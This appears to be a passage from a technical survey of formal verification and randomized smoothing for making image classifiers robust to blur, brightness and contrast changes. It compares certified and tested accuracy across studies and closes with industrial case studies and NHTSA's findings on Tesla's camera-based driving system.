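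Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Over 500 images, that allows at most 0.5 false certificates on average, which would change the certified accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. The error matters more for a single safety-critical image than for a published percentage.

Randomized smoothing takes a lot of computing time, which is hard to avoid. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture against pixel noise. Prediction without certification took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies of the picture, but the classifier abstained on 12% of ImageNet pictures. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000. Even with 100 copies per picture, a camera that takes 30 pictures a second would need 3,000 runs of the network every second.

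### Brightness without clipping

TSS's brightness guarantee requires two successive brightness shifts to equal a single shift by their sum, which is no longer true once pixels clip. If a camera has clipped two different pixels to white, randomly darkening the picture cannot restore the difference between them. The randomly shifted copies then differ from those used in the proof, so the guarantee does not apply to the clipped picture. Mohapatra and colleagues' deterministic method, by contrast, reproduces clipping exactly. Li and colleagues suggest treating the two clipping levels as extra random parameters, but their published results do not include this.

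Without clipping, a much simpler defence is to normalize each picture before classifying it. Subtracting the picture's average value from every pixel removes any uniform shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any contrast change. A network trained on such pictures gives the same answer at every brightness and contrast, with no vote and no statistics, so its certified accuracy equals its clean accuracy. Brightness changes are harder to handle when clipping destroys detail, and TSS's 70.0% on ImageNet does not cover that case. Gaussian blur has no equally simple remedy, so the blur guarantee is more valuable than the brightness guarantee.

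Li and colleagues tested a classifier smoothed over Gaussian blur, movement, brightness and contrast on severity-5 pictures from ImageNet-C, which fall outside the guaranteed set. It classified 33.0% correctly under Gaussian blur, against 11.2% for an ordinary network, and 25.6% against 14.0% under defocus blur. Under motion blur it got 11.4% against 14.2%, a difference small enough to be chance in a sample of 500. It did much worse than the ordinary network under brightness changes, with 35.8% against 56.8%. The ordinary network's score there counts against Li and colleagues' suspicion that the brightened pictures are too badly damaged to recognize. The smoothed classifier's lower clean accuracy, 61.6% against 74.4%, explains part of the gap. Clipping may explain some of the rest, because the benchmark's brightened pictures are already clipped and smoothing then shifts their brightness again.

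## Verified and tested figures for the same model

Li and colleagues certified and attacked the same smoothed classifiers on the same 500 images from each test set. Each model's true robust accuracy therefore lies between its certified and tested figures. Each image counts for 0.2 percentage points.

The tested figures below are the lowest from three attacks: 100 settings drawn evenly from the range, 100 settings drawn more often near its ends, and a step-by-step search from 100 starting points. The last column gives the results for an ordinary network under the same attacks. That network's clean accuracy is 74.4% on ImageNet and 88.6% on CIFAR-10.

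| Change and range | Clean (%) | Tested (%) | Certified (%) | Gap (points) | Ordinary network, tested (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet** | | | | | |
| Gaussian blur, squared radius up to 36 | 59.2 | 52.6 | 51.6 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| Brightness, 40% either way | 72.2 | 70.4 | 70.0 | 0.4 | 18.4 |
| Contrast and brightness, 40% each | 72.2 | 68.4 | 61.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Blur up to 10, movement up to 10 pixels, contrast and brightness 20% each | 61.6 | 47.4 | 32.8 | 14.6 | 4.0 |
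| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| Gaussian blur, squared radius up to 16 | 76.2 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Brightness, 40% either way | 87.8 | 87.2 | 87.0 | 0.2 | 42.6 |
| Contrast and brightness, 40% each | 86.8 | 85.8 | 82.4 | 3.4 | 9.6 |
| Blur up to 1, movement up to 5 pixels, contrast and brightness 10% each | 77.6 | 67.6 | 58.2 | 9.4 | 5.6 |

On ImageNet, the gap between tested and certified accuracy is 0.4 points for brightness changes alone, 7.0 for brightness and contrast, and 14.6 for brightness, contrast, blur and movement combined. The last gap is the largest even though that combination allows only half as much change in brightness and contrast. CIFAR-10 shows the same pattern on a smaller scale.

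Smoothing for blur lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet by 15.2 percentage points, and smoothing for brightness lowers it by 2.2. Whether smoothing raises overall accuracy depends on how often damaging blur or brightness changes occur. Suppose a share $q$ of photographs are each blurred by the most damaging amount in the range and the rest are clean. The ordinary network then classifies at most $74.4 - 66.2q$ percent correctly, and the smoothed one at least $59.2 - 7.6q$ percent. The smoothed network is certain to be more accurate once $q$ exceeds about 26%. For brightness, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 4%.

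The ordinary network is a weak baseline because it was trained only on clean pictures. The networks inside the smoothed classifiers were trained on randomly transformed pictures, with an extra penalty for inconsistent answers, so the table cannot separate the benefit of that training from the benefit of voting. Voting does little for certification without suitable training. When Li and colleagues smoothed an ordinary ImageNet network and one trained with AugMix, both had a certified accuracy of 0.0% for the four-part combination.

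Li and colleagues' text incorrectly gives the ordinary network's ImageNet accuracy under random brightness changes as 21.8%. Their table gives 19.6%, and their detailed results contain 21.8% only for the step-by-step search. With the table's figure, the success rate of random brightness changes is about 74% instead of 71%.

### What happened to the 500 images

The percentages convert into counts of ImageNet photographs, assuming that every photograph that survived the attacks was also classified correctly without any change.

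| Change | Wrong when clean | Broken by an attack | Undecided | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 204 | 33 | 5 | 258 |
| Brightness | 139 | 9 | 2 | 350 |
| Contrast and brightness | 139 | 19 | 35 | 307 |
| All four changes | 192 | 71 | 73 | 164 |

For blur, only five photographs passed testing without being certified, so a perfect proof method could raise certified accuracy by at most one percentage point. Any larger gain would require a better classifier. For the four-part combination, there are 73 such photographs, so better proofs could add up to 14.6 points.

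With 500 images, the 95% confidence interval around 51.6% extends about 4.4 points either way, which is much wider than the gap for blur. The growth of the gap from two images to 73 is far too large to be due to chance.

### GSmooth under attack

Hao and colleagues made a similar comparison on CIFAR-10. Their attack was a version of PGD that averages over many random copies to account for the randomness of the vote.

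| Change | Tested (%) | Certified (%) | Gap (points) | Ordinary network, tested (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 68.1 | 67.4 | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| "Brightness" | 85.9 | 82.5 | 3.4 | 9.6 |
| Rotational blur | 45.0 | 39.7 | 5.3 | 33.1 |
| Defocus blur | 25.5 | 25.0 | 0.5 | 16.6 |

The row labelled "brightness" probably covers contrast as well, since 82.5% is also the certified accuracy reported for the two together. The ordinary network's figures in the first two rows match those of Li and colleagues to the decimal place, so they may not come from a separate measurement.

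Defocus has the lowest certified accuracy, at 25.0%, and the smallest gap, with 25.5% accuracy under attack. The certified figure is low because the smoothed classifier gets about three quarters of the pictures wrong at some permitted strength, not because the proof method fails. More computing time for proofs would barely raise it, but different noise levels or better training might.

### Loose bounds

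A proof method has to allow for the worst case consistent with the available information about the classifier, and the real classifier often performs better than that. Li and colleagues give an example by widening the ranges while keeping the same classifiers. In the contrast rows, brightness could also change by up to 40%.

| Range on ImageNet | Tested (%) | Certified (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
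| Contrast up to 40% | 68.4 | 61.4 | 7.0 |
| Contrast up to 45% | 68.2 | 55.8 | 12.4 |
| Contrast up to 50% | 67.6 | 45.0 | 22.6 |
| Blur, squared radius up to 36 | 52.6 | 51.6 | 1.0 |
| Blur, squared radius up to 40 | 51.2 | 50.0 | 1.2 |
| Blur, squared radius up to 44 | 49.8 | 48.8 | 1.0 |

Widening the contrast range removed 82 certificates, but the attacks caused errors on only four more photographs. The attacks had only two parameters to search, so they are unlikely to have missed many failures, and the loose bound for this combination is the more likely cause of the gap. For blur, the verified and tested figures fall together, so the lost certificates mostly reflect real errors.

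Tightening the bound for contrast and brightness would require finding the worst base classifier for both changes at once. Bound propagation methods usually tighten their bounds by splitting the range more finely.

### Time limits

Published verification runs stop after seconds or minutes, so even a complete verifier leaves some images undecided. The annual verification competition sets a time limit for each problem, and the limits for one benchmark can total at most six hours. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that two verifiers, αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT, attempted all 16 benchmarks in the main track on the same type of machine. αβ-CROWN produced 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples, and NeuralSAT produced 1,382 and 1,055. αβ-CROWN therefore decided 138 more problems, a difference due only to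 the choice of verifier. Most of the problems concern properties other than blur and brightness.

A longer time limit helps only with images on which the verifier was still working when time ran out. If an incomplete method has finished and returned "unknown", extra time helps only if the program can split the problem further. Papers that report timeouts and "unknown" results separately let readers see which remedy applies. Pooling the results of several verifiers also narrows the gap between verified and tested figures without weakening the proofs, as with the three programs run on the motion blur cases in the VeriDou study.

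### Too few samples

The number of random copies limits what can be certified for a smoothed classifier, much as a time limit would. Li and colleagues certified no ImageNet photograph for movements of up to 100 pixels when the random movement had a standard deviation of 20 pixels. Certifying a movement of 100 pixels, or five standard deviations, would take about 24 million copies, all classified the same way, and their procedure draws 100,000. With a standard deviation of 40 pixels, certified accuracy for the same movements was 55.4%. Clean accuracy was 70.0% in both cases.

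Rotation also requires sampling angles, because software blends neighbouring pixels when it rotates a picture. Li and colleagues certify a finite set of angles and use a finer set to bound how much a picture at any angle in between can differ from the picture at the nearest certified angle. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for rotations of up to 10° with brightness changes of up to 10%, all for the same network and noise level.

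| Certified angles | Finer steps between neighbouring angles | Seconds to compute the bound | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 556 | 2,000 | 22.5 | 70.2 |
| 556 | 200 | 1.97 | 42.0 |
| 56 | 2,000 | 1.90 | 1.2 |
| 56 | 200 | 0.27 | 0.0 |

The lowest tested accuracy for this range was 76.0%. Using fewer samples would have saved 22 seconds per image but widened the gap between tested and certified accuracy from about six points to 76. Because too few samples can cause a low certified accuracy, it helps to look for a run with more samples before attributing the result to the classifier.

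### Weak attacks

The gap also widens from above when an attack misses errors that exist. Li and colleagues' results for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, under contrast and brightness changes of up to 40%, show how much this can matter:

| Accuracy (%) by number of starts | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings drawn evenly | 48.0 | 40.0 | 27.2 | 21.0 |
| Settings drawn near the ends | 32.0 | 23.2 | 14.8 | 9.6 |
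| Step-by-step search | 17.0 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 11.8 |

A tester who tried ten evenly drawn settings would have reported 48.0% for a network whose true robust accuracy is at most 9.6%.

The step-by-step search looks best with few starts, but each start takes more runs of the network than a random draw. Li and colleagues call it PGD, although it uses no derivatives. It moves each parameter up and down by a tenth of the range, keeps the picture with the highest loss, and repeats this ten times. With two parameters, each start takes about 40 runs, so ten starts take more runs than 100 random draws, and they find fewer errors than 100 draws near the ends. For brightness alone, it was the weakest of the three methods, leaving 50.8% accuracy with 100 starts against 42.6% for draws near the ends. Li and colleagues suspect that following the loss can lead the search away from settings that change the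 network's answer.

The smoothed classifier's accuracy varied much less between attacks, from 85.8% to 86.2% for the same changes. Its certificates also show that accuracy should stay at or above 82.4% under any attack within the range, apart from the small chance of error in each certificate.

Li and colleagues report the model's lowest accuracy under the three attacks. This tested figure could be improved without new attacks by counting a photograph as broken if any of the three breaks it. Different attacks may break different photographs, so this count could lower the figure further.

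Even a strong attack can miss an error. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify particular altered inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else nearby. They planted 260 such counterexamples, then searched for them using PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, together with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The attacks missed 206 of them. In the two networks examined more closely, the counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 per value away from inputs that the network classified correctly.

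These networks are artificial, and the attacks had to search 10 to 75 independent input values instead of one or two transformation parameters. For a blur or brightness range, the best way to narrow the gap is probably to test a fine grid of settings and also search near those where two class scores are almost equal.

### Different models and ranges

Some published comparisons use a different network for each method. Li and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 82.4% for contrast and brightness changes on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.0% for DeepG, even though DeepG had the easier range of 30% either way. However, they ran DeepG on the networks that came with its code, which had not been trained with their own method. The 82.4-point difference therefore reflects differences in both the proof method and the network.

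Their MNIST figure for Semantify-NN, "at most 74%", is not a measurement at all. Mohapatra and colleagues reported average verified strengths, and Li and colleagues turned such averages into upper limits with Markov's inequality:

$$P(r \ge t) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[r]}{t}$$

Here $r$ is the strength verified for an image and $t$ is the end of the range. For rotation, an average verified strength of 46.24° means that at most 46.24/50, or 92.48%, of images can be verified up to 50°. The true share could be far lower. The two methods also certify different sets of pictures, because only Semantify-NN allows for clipping.

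Running every method on the same network, images and range would remove these differences. Some mismatch would remain with smoothing, because its certificate applies to the vote, while bound propagation normally analyses the base network. Attacking both the vote and the base network would at least show how much the two classifiers differ.

### What a low verified fraction means

VeriVis verified 28.5% of ImageNet pictures under median smoothing. Mziou-Sallami and Adjed's bounds for arbitrary blur kernels verified at most 30% of correctly classified digits. These percentages aren't directly comparable because they cover different images and different types of blur.

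VeriVis checks every permitted picture, so the classifier's answer did change on the other 71.5%, and a better checking program could not reduce that number. Bound propagation can fail to prove robustness even where it exists, so any number of the other 70% of digits could be robust.

Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, call a method sound if it never passes a network that violates the property. Most practical tools are sound but incomplete, and Yuan and colleagues warn that the approximations in these tools may often cause false positives, meaning false alarms about safe networks.

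A verifier may approximate the set of permitted images, as with the bounds for arbitrary blur kernels, or it may approximate the network's behavior. Yuan and colleagues include brightness and contrast among the changes that a verifier can describe exactly. For these changes, failed proofs usually come from the network analysis, so switching to a complete verifier can help.

Researchers can remove most of the ambiguity by running an attack on every image they fail to verify and, as in the VeriDou study, reporting counterexamples separately from undecided cases.

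### Proofs about the wrong change

A correct proof that a classifier withstands some changes to a photograph does not cover other changes. *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this for brightness. Its system, AuditAI, relies on a generative model, a network that produces realistic pictures from short lists of numbers called codes. An encoder turns a photograph into a code, and the classifier works from that code. Bharadhwaj and colleagues looked for directions in the space of codes that correspond to recognizable features, such as how sunny a scene is. They then used bound propagation to prove that the classifier's answer stays the same when the code moves a certain distance in that direction.

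In one experiment, Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested a classifier that decided whether a picture of a tower showed vegetation. They certified images against changes in the brightness direction and then changed the brightness of the pixels directly. Of 1,000 certified images, 96 (9.6%) could be attacked this way with the smaller certified range, and 85 (8.5%) with a range three times as wide. The difference is small enough to be chance.

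The proof starts from the latent code, so it does not cover the encoder. Adding the same amount to every pixel may shift the code in several directions at once and move it outside the certified set. When the generative model makes a tower sunnier, it may also sharpen the shadows and make the sky bluer, which a uniform shift does not do. AuditAI includes a check for new photographs, but it covers only the part of the code that represents the feature in question.

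Bharadhwaj and colleagues present the low percentages as evidence that their certificates hold for real pixel changes. Yet nearly one certificate in ten may fail for the change it is named after, which is a lot for something described as a guarantee. But the researchers judged whether an image was attackable with CROWN-IBP, a bound propagation method that can fail to verify a robust image, so the number of real errors could be anywhere from 0 to 96. Running the classifier on those 96 images at a few dozen brightness levels would probably settle most of them.

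Yuan and colleagues also certify robustness to changes in a generative model's latent code. They train the model so that each direction in the code changes one feature continuously. The permitted pictures can then be represented as a line segment, which a complete verifier can handle. This makes the proof more precise, but it still covers only pictures that the generative model produces.

A proof can cover the right kind of change but at a strength too small to matter. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark that tests object recognition under camera movement, with shifts of about a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of 0.00025°. A high verified fraction on this benchmark would be little evidence of how well the model works with a camera on a moving robot.

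### Rounding errors

Most proofs describe a network that calculates with exact real numbers, whereas the network in use rounds after every step. Rounding can make the result depend on the order of the steps. In double precision, starting from $2^{53}$, adding 1 and then subtracting $2^{53}$ can give 0, but subtracting first gives 1. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so the same network can produce slightly different scores for the same image.

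*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that floating-point errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks with a hidden mechanism that detects the order or precision of the arithmetic and changes the network's behaviour. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the output of these networks correctly. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the proof would still describe the ideal network instead of the one in use.

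That result matters most to someone who receives a network from an untrusted source. In a network without such a mechanism, rounding should matter only when two scores almost tie. The 2025 competition gives some idea of how often that happens. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the results twice, first with no tolerance and then accepting counterexamples that missed by up to 0.000001.

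| Verifier | Proofs, no tolerance | Proofs, small tolerance | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,493 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,370 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,072 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 908 | 18 |
| NNV | 747 | 728 | 19 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 740 | 382 |

Apart from SobolBox, the verifiers lost at most 2.5% of their proofs. A loss of that size could reduce a certified accuracy of 70% to about 68%, a drop larger than the gap for brightness on ImageNet. Requiring the winning score to lead by at least a small margin would protect most proofs about ordinary networks. Szász and colleagues suggest a more thorough solution, fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit.

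### Software faults in verifiers

Verifiers are complicated programs and contain ordinary bugs. Even with no tolerance, Kaulen and colleagues counted 55 results from SobolBox, five from NeuralSAT and two from CORA as incorrect or lacking a required counterexample. The competition can detect a false proof only if another program finds a counterexample.

Zhou and colleagues hid counterexamples near certain inputs to their networks so that any "verified" result on one of those inputs would have to be false. αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT both returned such results on two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces small patches of values with their averages. Both programs relied on a software library that calculated bounds as if the patches never overlapped, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when they did. Their agreement was therefore no evidence that either was right. The library's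 developers have since fixed the fault.

The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly verified 90% and 100% of the cases with hidden counterexamples in two vision transformers. It had also reported proofs for every case in a transformer benchmark at the 2023 competition, but those proofs later turned out to be unsound. Its developers suspect a problem in how it interacts with an outside solver, but nobody has established the cause. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou produced no false proofs in these tests, although neither could handle the transformers.

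A false proof makes certified accuracy too high, which can narrow the gap between certified and tested accuracy and make a result look better. Attacking every certified image takes little compute, and a single successful attack reveals an error somewhere. The hidden counterexamples show that attacks can also miss faults. A stronger safeguard is to have the verifier write out its proof for a separate, simpler program to check. The competition's organisers hope to require this eventually.

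## Evidence from vision systems in use

Even without an attacker, cameras in use darken, brighten and blur images, often in several ways at once. A proof that a classifier is robust to digitally altered images applies to a real camera only to the extent that those alterations resemble the camera's.

### How cameras change their pictures

A camera collects light for a short time, the exposure, and then amplifies the signal by a gain. Automatic exposure adjusts both to keep the picture's brightness steady. It reacts to frames the camera has already taken, so the first frames after a car leaves a tunnel can be far too bright. It also tends to balance the frame as a whole, so a bright sky can leave the road too dark.

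Cameras can compensate for low light, but a longer exposure increases motion blur, a higher gain amplifies noise, and a wider aperture keeps fewer distances in focus. Pictures taken at night are therefore often noisy or blurred as well as dark, whereas many of the proofs described so far cover only one kind of change.

Vibration turns the camera slightly. When a camera turns sideways by an angle $\theta$, an object at the centre of the picture moves by

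$$f \tan\theta$$

pixels, where $f$ is the focal length measured in pixels. This is a special case of the geometry that Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, use to verify classifiers against camera movement. With $f = 1{,}000$, a turn of 0.1° moves the object by 1.7 pixels. A camera turning at 10° per second covers that angle in a hundredth of a second. If dim light stretches the exposure to a twenty-fifth of a second, the object leaves a streak 7 pixels long.

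A vibrating camera blurs the picture when it moves during an exposure and shifts the viewpoint when it moves between exposures. Durand and colleagues point out that proofs about pixel values may miss changes that begin in the scene, such as a new viewpoint or a moving shadow.

Glare adds stray light to the picture. If one patch of road has a brightness of 0.2 and its neighbour 0.1, the first is twice as bright. Adding 0.4 of stray light to both raises them to 0.6 and 0.5, so the first is only 20% brighter. Automatic exposure may respond by darkening the whole frame, which shrinks the difference between them. Where the sun shines straight into the lens, pixels clip to white.

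Defocus can last for the life of a camera. Small differences in assembly make two sensors of the same model blur a point of light differently, and heat or a knock can later move the lens.

### Why nearby frames fail together

A video camera takes many pictures of the same object, which would be a strong safeguard if errors on different frames were independent. Suppose a detector misses the car ahead in 2% of frames. If the misses were independent, the probability of missing it in ten given consecutive frames would be about $10^{-17}$. But a low sun causes glare in every frame for as long as the camera faces it. If the detector misses the car in every frame with glare and in no others, it misses the car throughout almost 2% of all ten-frame stretches.

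Let $\alpha$ be a condition that $n$ frames share, such as the strength of the glare, and $p(\alpha)$ the chance of failure on each frame under that condition. Even if the frames fail independently once $\alpha$ is fixed,

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ frames fail}) = \mathbb{E}\big[p(\alpha)^n\big] \;\ge\; \big(\mathbb{E}[p(\alpha)]\big)^n$$

As $n$ grows, the left side approaches the probability of meeting a condition under which the detector always fails. A benchmark's average error estimates only $\mathbb{E}[p(\alpha)]$, so it cannot distinguish isolated errors from long runs of errors. The difference matters on a road because two seconds of glare cover 60 frames at 30 frames per second, and a car at 70 mph travels about 63 metres in that time.

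### The runway object classifier

Researchers have applied proofs of robustness to brightness and contrast changes to at least one industrial prototype. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) verified a network that Airbus was developing to help pilots notice objects while taxiing. The images come from video that Airbus recorded on 400 flights over two years. The researchers cropped a grey-scale square of 224 by 224 pixels around each object and reduced it to 32 by 32. The network, with about 8,000 ReLU units, classifies each image as aircraft, vehicle, person or no object.

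The network classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly, a clean accuracy of 85.3%. The researchers tried to verify only those 1,145, using the complete solver Marabou and an extra layer in front of the network. They allowed brightness shifts of up to 0.5 in either direction and contrast factors from 0.1 to 1.9. Each query had a time limit of 6.25 hours, and each image had a total limit of 80 hours.

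| Largest change either way | Brightness: images proved safe, of 1,097 | Contrast: images proved safe, of 1,145 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,073 (97.8%) | 1,103 (96.3%) |
| 0.2 | 1,044 (95.2%) | 1,065 (93.0%) |
| 0.3 | 1,013 (92.3%) | 1,009 (88.1%) |
| 0.4 | 988 (90.1%) | 942 (82.3%) |
| 0.5 | 958 (87.3%) | 839 (73.3%) |
| 0.7 | – | 490 (42.8%) |
| 0.9 | – | 241 (21.0%) |

The brightness column leaves out 48 images whose analysis timed out. Every other image without a proof has a counterexample. For brightness shifts of up to 0.5, certified accuracy is 71.4% (958 of 1,342 images), and true robust accuracy is at most 75.0%. For contrast changes of up to 0.5, no analysis timed out, so true robust accuracy is exactly 62.5%. Five contrast queries remained unresolved in the whole study, all at 0.7 or above, although the text reports none.

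These small gaps come from a small network and a single varying parameter. The brightness formula also doesn't clip pixel values to the valid range. The researchers give the mean pixel value as 0.2585, so darkening by 0.5 would push an average pixel well below black. Some of the 139 counterexamples at that range may depend on these impossible values. Rechecking them with clipping would take very little time.

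The study also let every pixel change independently. With changes of up to 0.05, about 13 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, Marabou proved 235 images safe and found counterexamples for 325. The published counts do not include the other 537 images, on which Marabou presumably ran out of time. With changes of up to 0.1, it proved 14 images safe and found counterexamples for 829. With changes of up to 0.2, it proved two images safe.

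Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast changes. This follows partly from the definitions, because independent changes of up to 0.1 include every uniform shift of that size. The noise test varies 1,024 numbers, and the solver searches for the worst pattern of changes. Real sensor noise is random and unlikely to form that pattern, so the comparison is weak evidence that sensor noise threatens this network more than exposure changes do.

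Combining noise with brightness shifts is a harder test, and a more realistic one for a dim airport. With noise of up to 0.05, adding brightness shifts of up to 0.4 cut the number of proofs from 235 to 69 and raised the number of counterexamples from 325 to 533. Shifts of up to 0.5 gave 52 proofs and a reported 1,093 counterexamples. These add up to exactly 1,145, so the counterexample figure probably includes every image without a proof, whether or not the solver found an error.

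A counterexample in a small range also lies in every larger one, and a proof for a large range covers every smaller one. To save time, the researchers' program therefore follows the boundary between proofs and counterexamples across the grid of noise and brightness ranges. This avoided 59% of the queries but left 13,231 to run. Airbus does not plan to use this network in its products and is developing more robust ones. The researchers name larger networks, sharper pictures and simultaneous changes of brightness and contrast as the next steps.

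### The wildfire detector

*veriFIRE*, a paper from a collaboration between the Hebrew University and the defence company Elbit Systems, describes a system that searches infrared video from aircraft for new fires. The paper describes the system as under consideration for use on aircraft in one passage, but describes its networks as already deployed in another. The first network picks out suspicious spots. The second compares a 25-by-25-pixel patch with the same place in an earlier frame and produces a confidence score. The system raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. The researchers verified the second network, which has 92,481 parameters.

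A distant fire in its first minutes fills less than one pixel. Its appearance depends mostly on the sensor's optics, which spread the light over a patch of about 5 by 5 pixels. Four numbers describe this patch: the fire's horizontal and vertical position within the central pixel, the width of the blur, and the fire's intensity. The background stays fixed, so the blur changes only that patch of the image.

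The small network that approximates the sensor manufacturer's blur function has layers of 64, 128 and 64 units. It takes the four numbers as input and outputs the 25 pixel values of the patch. A fixed layer adds the patch to a recorded background and passes the resulting picture to the detector. Together, the three parts form one network with four inputs. The verifier αβ-CROWN searched for a proof that the detector's score stays at or above the alert threshold for every allowed setting of those inputs. Each attempt ran on a graphics processor for up to four hours.

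A separate test checked whether increasing the brightness of only the fire, up to twice its original level, could ever lower the score below its starting value.

| Property | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert at every blur setting | 548 (27.3%) | 212 (10.5%) | 1,251 (62.2%) |
| Score never below its start as the fire brightens | 1,134 (56.4%) | 877 (43.6%) | 0 |

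For blur, the detector is reliable on between 27.3% and 89.5% of the backgrounds, which is too wide a range to judge its quality. Successful proofs took two and a quarter hours on average, so a longer time limit would probably settle some more cases. Counterexamples took 44 seconds to find on average.

The description of the set-up gives 1,698 blur queries, but the results add up to 2,011. The reported average time of 2,188 seconds matches the larger number only if every time-out counts as zero seconds. Counting each time-out as the full four hours would raise the average to about three hours.

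The 212 counterexamples are the most useful result. The researchers had set the minimum fire intensity at a level where the detector performed satisfactorily in random testing. The verifier still found settings at or above that intensity where the detector misses a fire on more than a tenth of the backgrounds. Such settings may be rare, which would explain why random testing missed them. The 877 failures in the brightness test are less alarming, because any fall in the score counts as a failure, even if the score stays far above the threshold. Elbit's engineers can use both kinds of failure to choose new training examples.

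### The error that the imitation adds

A proof about the imitation is not automatically a proof about the manufacturer's blur. Suppose the two patches never differ by more than $e$, and a patch difference of size $e$ changes the detector's score by at most $Le$. Then

$$\text{score with the manufacturer's blur} \;\ge\; \text{score with the imitation} - Le$$

A sound proof would have to show that the imitation's score exceeds the threshold by at least $Le$, but the published proofs show only that it reaches the threshold.

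The researchers argue that the error is negligible because it was below the sensor's noise floor in both training and validation. This is good evidence that the imitation is accurate at the settings they sampled. But each setting consists of four numbers that vary continuously, so many settings lie between the sampled ones. As with the surrogate in GSmooth, the results do not bound the error there.

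Even a true bound on the imitation error at the level of the sensor noise would not be enough, because the proofs do not include sensor noise and so do not show that the detector tolerates a disturbance of that size. Such a disturbance could lower a score from just above the threshold to below it. One remedy is to let each of the 25 patch values vary by the largest possible imitation error, but this would add 25 inputs for a verifier that already runs out of time on most cases. The researchers plan to verify the imitating network in future work.

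The error is much easier to handle for counterexamples, because anyone with the manufacturer's function can compute the exact patch at the failing setting and run the detector on it. If the detector still misses the fire, the failure does not depend on the imitation.

### Simulated changes and real ones

One industrial study uses real runway pictures with their brightness changed by formula, and the other uses synthetic wildfires on real backgrounds. Laboratory measurements by the sensor's manufacturer confirm the blur model, which is more support than most simulated blurs have. Neither study checks whether the images that fail under simulated changes are the same ones that fail when a real camera is out of focus or badly exposed, so they cannot show how well robustness to simulated changes predicts performance in the field.

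A photo taken in low light should be noisier than a darkened copy of a bright photo, partly because light arrives as separate photons. A pixel that collects 1,600 photons has a random error of about 40, or 2.5%. With a sixteenth of the light, it collects 100 photons and has an error of about 10, or 10%. Darkening the original file by the same factor shrinks the signal and the error together, so the error stays at 2.5%. A classifier could therefore pass every test on darkened files and still fail in real low light because of noise.

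Simulated blur makes the streaks from bright lights too faint, so it is far too mild for night driving. A headlight may be 50 times the maximum brightness a camera can record, and the camera stores it as plain white, a value of 1. If the camera shakes and spreads the light over ten pixels, each pixel still receives five times the maximum, and the picture shows a solid white streak. Blurring the stored file instead spreads the value of 1 over ten pixels, which gives a faint grey streak of 0.1.

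To test the simulations directly, researchers could photograph the same objects at several exposures and focus settings, apply matching changes to the best photograph in software, and compare which real and simulated images the classifier gets wrong. This would show whether the simulations reproduce the individual failures as well as the average failure rate.

### Official findings on Tesla in glare, fog and dust

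The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) since October 2024. FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras to perceive the road. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. NHTSA is examining whether that software detects poor visibility and warns the driver in time.

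NHTSA closed the first stage of its investigation on March 18, 2026, with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

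These findings connect degraded camera images with crashes, but NHTSA states them as concerns and has not declared a defect. It does not attribute any crash to a classifier whose output changed because the image became brighter or blurrier. Thick dust can hide a car entirely, and no classifier can recognize a car that doesn't appear in the image. A driver-assistance system can still be safe in dust if it detects that its view is obscured and alerts the driver early enough, but the agency doubts this ability.

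Tesla began work on an update to the detection software on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Using the sensor's signal more directly could preserve detail that later processing discards, but it cannot recover detail from pixels that have reached their maximum value.

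The second stage, an engineering analysis, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002. In the document that opened it, which has the same title, NHTSA extends its concern to the updated software and adds six recent incidents for review. Calculating a crash rate from these counts would require knowing how far the cars drove in such conditions. The agency also believes limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

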